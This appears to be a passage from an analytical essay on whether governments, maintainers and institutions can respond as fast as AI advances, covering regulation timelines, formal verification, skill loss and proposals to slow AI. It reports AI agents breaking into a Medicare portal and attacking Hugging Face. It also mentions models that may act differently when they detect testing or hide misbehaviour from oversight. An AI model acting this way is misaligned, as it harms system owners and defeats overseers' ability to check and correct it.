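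A useful measure would be the share of users who installed a fix within 90 days, calculated separately for the serious flaws reported each month. If that share rose while the number of reports kept growing, the response would be catching up. The share of all reported flaws that maintainers have patched is less informative, because it tends to rise simply as the early reports get older. The number of flaws exploited each month would also be useful, since a few flaws that attackers use every day could do more harm than a long list of minor ones that nobody exploits.

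So far, people have mostly responded by rationing their effort. CISA tells agencies which flaws can wait. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, so that more people can help assess them, though attackers can read them too. Rationing is sensible in the short term, but it does not by itself increase the number of flaws that people can repair.

### A limit on scientific papers

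Scientists have tried rationing as well. Researchers use arXiv, a free online archive, to share papers before journals review them, and moderators decide whether each paper belongs there. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and the moderators were seeing many thin papers on very narrow subjects. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI.

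Despite the limit, submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported. Because October is a day longer than September, submissions per day rose by only about 1 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent a month at the earlier doubling rate. One month is too short to tell whether the limit or chance slowed the growth.

The limit applies to each submitter, so it doesn't stop new submitters from adding to the total, and co-authors can take turns submitting. It could still succeed without reducing the total if it stopped a few people from sending dozens of weak papers. To find out, arXiv would need to track how long papers wait for a decision, what share the moderators reject and how many papers come from people who used to submit more than two a month. If waiting times fell while submissions kept rising, the moderators would be coping, unless the times fell only because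 they read each paper less carefully and left more of the screening to readers.

### A law that took years and an accord that took months

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how AI is developing faster than governments gather evidence and make rules. That leaves governments less time to resolve Collingridge's dilemma, the choice between acting before they know what harm a technology will do and acting after it has become expensive to change.

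The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI. It bans a few uses and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and governments agree on it | December 2023 | 32 |
| It enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
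| Rules for general-purpose AI models begin to apply | August 2025 | 52 |
| Original date for most high-risk rules | August 2026 | 64 |
| Postponed date for uses such as hiring and lending | December 2027 | 80 |
| Postponed date for AI built into regulated products | August 2028 | 88 |

The EU's proposed AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months later. Lawmakers adapted by adding some during negotiations, though this also gave them more to negotiate. They later postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, largely because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready.

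If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 22-fold during the sixteen-month postponement for uses such as hiring. That figure probably overstates how much the delay matters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect employers and banks to adopt AI slowly, and rules about how a bank uses AI matter only once the bank uses it. The figure is a better guide to the effect of delaying rules about the most capable models, because AI companies can use those models themselves as soon as they exist.

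The United States has moved faster by relying on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The first deadline was set about three months after the signing, which is less time than a time horizon takes to double. But the companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors would have little to check against at first.

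The comparison also depends on the starting date. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply after 33 months, and the Commission could fine companies for breaking them after 45. The American accord came after 46 months and is voluntary, so companies that break it face no fine. The White House had already obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, including a promise to let outsiders test their models. The accord is weak evidence of progress unless someone can show what companies did because of those earlier commitments.

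To judge whether the law is catching up, it would be useful to record how long each new danger went without an enforceable rule and how much the technology changed in that time. The dates of announcements cannot settle the question. If the EU's next AI rule took three years instead of nearly seven, that would be a real improvement, but the law would still fall behind if AI had meanwhile begun advancing three times as fast.

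### Three months before Australia knew

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

During those three months the government could not check its other systems for the same weakness, warn other agencies or decide whether patients needed to know. Better technology would not have shortened the last step much, since telling a government about a breach takes only a phone call. European data-protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator after it learns of a breach of personal data, so companies can work to much shorter deadlines when the law sets them.

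OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in faster, on 21 July, the same month as the attack. Business Standard reported that the agents took only hours to do work that would probably have taken a human weeks, so even a disclosure within days would have come after the attack was over. Protecting the first victim requires faster detection or better barriers, though prompt reporting can still protect later ones.

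Two incidents are too few to show a trend, and the number of reported incidents could mislead in either direction because it depends on both how often agents misbehave and how honest companies are about it. A useful public record would show when each incident happened, when the company noticed it, when it told the people affected and when it fixed the cause. If the time between noticing incidents and telling those affected fell from months to days, reporting would be improving even in a year with more incidents. If companies reported promptly but kept noticing incidents late, governments would need to press for better monitoring rather than faster notification.

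## Using AI to respond faster, or slowing AI down

If a response takes 36 months and the technology doubles every six, the technology grows 64-fold before the response takes effect. Halving the response time cuts that growth to eightfold, and so does slowing the technology until it doubles every twelve months. People object to the two remedies for different reasons. Critics of faster, AI-assisted responses worry that machines would do the adapting. Critics of slowing AI worry that rivals would not slow down, that sick people would wait longer for cures, or that the leading companies would write the rules.

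### What AI could speed up

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), safety could plausibly improve or suffer as AI companies hand more of their own research to AI. AI might learn to forecast how and when criminals would attack. If forecasting is easier to automate than weapons design, faster AI research would leave people better defended at any given level of danger. But safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because its results are harder to measure. Researchers can quickly tell whether a model solves more problems, but a model that hides its misbehaviour may look just like one that behaves well.

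They also define an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can narrow this gap by taking over routine coding, which frees researchers to check results. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor the agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. But AI also produces far more code and experiments to check. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

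Suppose a team makes 100 changes to its software each week and reviews them all. With AI it makes 1,000, and because its members no longer write code, they have time to review 300. If automated checks can safely clear 80 per cent of the changes, the team can review the other 200. If the checks can clear only half, 500 changes need human review and the team can't get to 200 of them.

The result also depends on whether the company uses the time it saves for reviewing. Chan and colleagues point out that it might build more capable models instead. They want companies to record how researchers spend their time, how often AI-made errors escape review, and whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams. There is still little evidence on any of this, so it is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

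### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has most clearly shortened response times in software checking. Programmers usually look for flaws by running a program on many inputs, but a program that passes a million tests could still crash on the next input. A formal proof can show that no permitted input will crash the program.

Such proofs used to take far too much work for ordinary software. The team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had, in a few weeks, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs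 are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that would take a person about 25 years to read at one line a second, eight hours every working day, but nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, formally verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so an AI model that invents a false step has to try again.

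The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 team proved something harder. They showed that their code does what its specification says, while Claude's proofs show that programs will not crash or misuse memory, which means those programs can still give wrong answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists further limits: the proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of one type of computer, and the libraries may still contain other bugs.

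The project is still strong evidence for Crawford's view that innovation helps people deal with the problems it causes. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, which could spare volunteer maintainers from handling hundreds of reports one by one.

### The steps that stay at human speed

Before anyone can prove that a program does what it should, somebody has to define what that is. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz calls this a major difficulty, because software is messier than mathematics and its designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people use it.

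Another Anthropic experiment shows how much a clear definition helps. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. It found 11 when it reviewed the code without further help, and 20 when the researchers also told it the rules.

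AI is getting better at working out the rules for itself, though. Without any hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Mythos 5.2 may have found some of them because they were in its training data. But of the nine bugs that no model recognised when asked about them, Mythos 5.2 found five and Sonnet 4.5 none. So people may soon have to specify less, at least where a program's purpose is clear from its code.

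A computer can check whether a tax program follows the tax code, but people have to settle whether the tax is fair. Suppose a government needs six months to detect a problem, six to study it, 18 to agree on a remedy and six to carry it out. If AI makes every step except agreement ten times faster, the total falls from 36 months to about 20. A technology that doubles every six months would then grow about tenfold before the remedy was in place, instead of 64-fold. Making those steps instant would save less than two more months, because agreement would still take 18.

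AI might also help parties reach agreement, for instance by finding compromises that negotiators have missed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building such tools now and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn against leaving every problem to future AI advisers, because some problems will arrive before trustworthy advisers do. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may also be possible only before such advisers exist, perhaps because a country that already knows it is ahead has little reason to share.

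Outside inspection is also slow. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to what its own employees have. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. They could have AI read the documents, but they would then depend on it to pick out what matters.

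### If machines do the adapting

Mathematicians already face this situation. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. It is too long for anyone to read, but the organisation that develops Lean confirmed it the next day. Mathematicians can now be confident that the hypothesis is true without having followed the argument. Whether they have kept up depends on whether that requires understanding the answers or only having reliable ones.

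Optimists can reply that people have always relied on tools and institutions they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Most people who use money can't explain what a central bank does. Chan and colleagues give the example of programming languages that let people write complicated software without dealing with the computer's basic instructions. Few programmers read those instructions, but their programs still do roughly what they want.

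This is a good reply where people can recognise a failure and do something about it. A patient can tell whether aspirin has cured her headache, and can stop taking it if it hasn't. The reply is weaker if people judge an AI system using reports that the system itself writes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, raises a problem that better understanding would not solve. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could fill most of these roles, institutions could keep running well but have less reason to look after people. For example, a government that relies on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy enough to work. One that relies on taxes from a few AI companies could more safely neglect them, as some oil-rich governments do.

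In their account, no AI system has to rebel, and nobody has to intend the result. Companies use AI because their competitors do, and ministries use it to get faster answers. As people lose economic power, they also find it harder to influence politics, so they may be unable to get the rules that would protect them. The people in such a society would have lost control, even though it might handle epidemics and cyberattacks better than any society before it.

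A reasonable objection is that people can keep political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but democracies spend a lot on them because they vote. However, today's pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and nobody knows whether voting rights would protect people as well if hardly anyone worked. Kulveit and colleagues identify a real pressure, but they do not show how strong it would be or how fast it would act.

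### When AI help weakens the ability to adapt

People can take back control from AI only if they still know how to do the work. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models how they might lose that ability. People learn to handle unfamiliar problems partly by struggling with them, as when a mechanic tests several explanations for a strange noise. If AI always supplies the answer, the mechanic may repair more cars this month but be worse at fixing a new kind of engine next year.

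In the simplest version of the model, adaptive capacity z runs from 0 to 1 and changes as follows:

dz/dt = ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here s is how much people explore problems for themselves, η is how quickly exploration builds capacity, and ρ is how quickly unused capacity fades. AI use, a, reduces exploration according to s = s₀ − αa, where s₀ is the amount of exploration without AI and α is how strongly AI replaces it. The table uses the values from Battu's example, η = 4, ρ = 1, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6.

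| AI use, a | Exploration, s | Level at which capacity settles | Lowest capacity that can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0 | none |

As AI use rises from 0 to 0.58, people lose less than half their capacity. Just above 0.58, the two levels in the last columns meet and vanish, and capacity then declines towards zero. The same mathematics describes the earlier model, which tips when its resting point meets the hilltop. In that model the ability to follow changing conditions was fixed or growing, whereas here the AI that people use to keep up reduces their own ability to do so.

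The decline would be easy to miss because people would still do well at familiar tasks. Employers would also have too little reason to prevent it, because they get the extra output now while much of the later harm falls on other employers and the public.

If capacity drops below the level in the last column, giving up AI is not enough to restore it, and people need deliberate retraining. In Battu's example, that level is only 0.05 once people stop using AI, so they would have to lose about 95 per cent of their capacity before the loss became permanent. The risk of lasting damage therefore looks smaller than the threshold at 0.58 suggests.

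The threshold also depends on two assumptions. The first, represented by the z² in the equation, is that capacity is especially hard to rebuild when little of it remains, for example because no experienced mechanics are left to teach apprentices. Battu notes that under a different assumption about rebuilding, people would recover smoothly. The second is that AI replaces exploration. If an AI system asked a doctor for her own diagnosis first, or suggested explanations she had not considered, α could be negative and AI use would increase her capacity.

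The values are illustrative, so 0.58 is not an estimate of a safe limit for a real workplace. Battu proposes testing the idea by comparing how people handle new problems without AI after they have used it for a long time. Autopilots do much of the ordinary flying, but airlines already guard against a similar loss by having pilots practise emergencies in simulators.

### Asking for a brake

Slowing AI would give people more time to respond without requiring them to hand more of the response to machines. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about automated AI research. They warned that AI systems might soon advance faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone together, and they asked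 the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

The letter asks for the means to slow AI down later. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people can support developing those means even if they disagree about when to use them. Gold's CNN article, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described the letter as a call for a slowdown, which is more than it asks for. Some signatories had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

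Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

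Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and a global agreement that includes China.

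He also suggests checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A company whose model reached a certain level of capability would have to show that the model was safe in specified ways before going further. Checkpoints have an advantage over a fixed slowdown because they hold development back until the safety work is done, even if it takes longer than expected. But they depend on tests good enough to identify an unsafe model, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

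### How a waiting period could limit acceleration

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a law, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would have a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

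If progress is speeding itself up, making a company wait after each model before starting the next can make a large difference, even if the wait is short. Suppose the first model takes twelve months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without the wait, the company could on paper build infinitely many models in a finite time, as with Yudkowsky's self-improving researchers. In this example, it would take two years.

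| Wait after each model | Models ready for use within three years |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| 14 days | 26 |
| 90 days | 4 |

With a fixed wait, each model takes at least that long, however fast research becomes. The real effect would probably be weaker, because older models could keep working on the next one during the wait, and companies might make a bigger improvement with each model. Still, a delay that seems trivial today could matter a great deal if AI research became very fast.

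### Competition, lost benefits and capture

The most common objection is that a careful company will lose to less careful rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The site, which is hostile to his plan, also notes that Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the time horizons of a rival's models grow by about 30 per cent in six weeks if it doesn't pause.

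An agreement among American companies would deal with part of this problem, but Amodei says their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not slow down, American ones could not take the extra year or two he wants without falling behind. He hopes to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those restrictions might buy time, but they could also make China less willing to sign the global agreement that his third step requires. Competition is therefore a strong objection to slowing down alone. It is a weaker objection to slowing down together, though nobody has yet shown how to verify that every country is complying.

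Delaying AI could also cause deaths by postponing medical cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay in AI led to ten million deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, the delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of everyone dying in a catastrophe by more than about 0.12 percentage points.

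Whether people would accept that trade depends largely on how likely they think such a catastrophe is. The calculation also assumes that a year's delay in AI delays cures by a year. The delay in cures could be smaller, since new drugs spend years in trials that AI does little to shorten. A delay that companies do not use to improve safety would cause deaths without any benefit.

Some critics distrust the people who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the government. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect them from newcomers, and that Amodei had not explained who would hold the regulators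 accountable.

Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason to examine each rule separately. A waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because rivals could catch up while it waited, so a leader would be unlikely to propose one to protect itself. Expensive audits are more likely to favour large companies, unless they apply only to the most capable models. Karpf's concern has stronger support from another fact: before METR published its findings, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The public can rely on evaluators only if they have a legal right to publish such evidence.

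### How to use the extra time

Amodei wants companies to spend the time gained from a slowdown on better operations, alignment, testing and ways of seeing what happens inside a model, all of which would improve AI systems themselves. Schools, hospitals and governments also need time to prepare, and they have some even without a slowdown.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she explains that a dangerous new ability first appears in a few very expensive models. The cost of building a similar model then falls until many people can afford one. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by roughly two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million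 in a little over four years.

Toner thinks governments should use this period to prepare, because stopping the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls as the necessary computers became cheaper. If the best models began to help amateurs make dangerous viruses, for example, governments could use the buffer to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and to improve outbreak detection.

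The buffer shrinks if AI research speeds up. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same model would cost $1 million after two years. Stealing or publishing the model could end the buffer immediately. The buffer also gives no protection from the companies that build the first models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the most capable of them was still unreleased, so Hugging Face had no buffer.

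*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and three colleagues, offers a way to decide what to do in the time available. They take AI's abilities and spread as given, look for points at which people can still reduce the harm, and group the possible measures by when they take effect. A cyberattack on a hospital illustrates how these groups differ.

| Type of measure | Purpose | Example for the hospital |
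|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Prevent the harmful use of AI | Police make such attacks riskier for criminals |
| Defend | Stop the use from causing harm | The hospital repairs flaws in its computers |
| Remedy | Limit the damage after harm occurs | Staff restore patient records from a backup |

Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle in which people assess the risks, choose measures and carry them out. Because some measures take longer than others, a government can start with the fastest. If the buffer lasts two years and replacing a hospital's old computers takes three, the hospital is exposed for a year, but it can set up backups and practise working on paper within months. A slowdown that extended the buffer by a year would give the hospital time to finish replacing the computers, provided it did not respond by starting later.

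Slowing a technology is one way of adapting to it. Governments already do this with medicines, which companies may not sell until they have tested them, and few people consider that a failure to adapt. Garreau likewise counted successful restraint among the signs that people were prevailing. But deciding to slow AI also takes time, and an international decision requires the kind of agreement that has usually been the slowest step. The July letter's signatories therefore have a good case for developing the means to slow AI before anyone agrees to use them.
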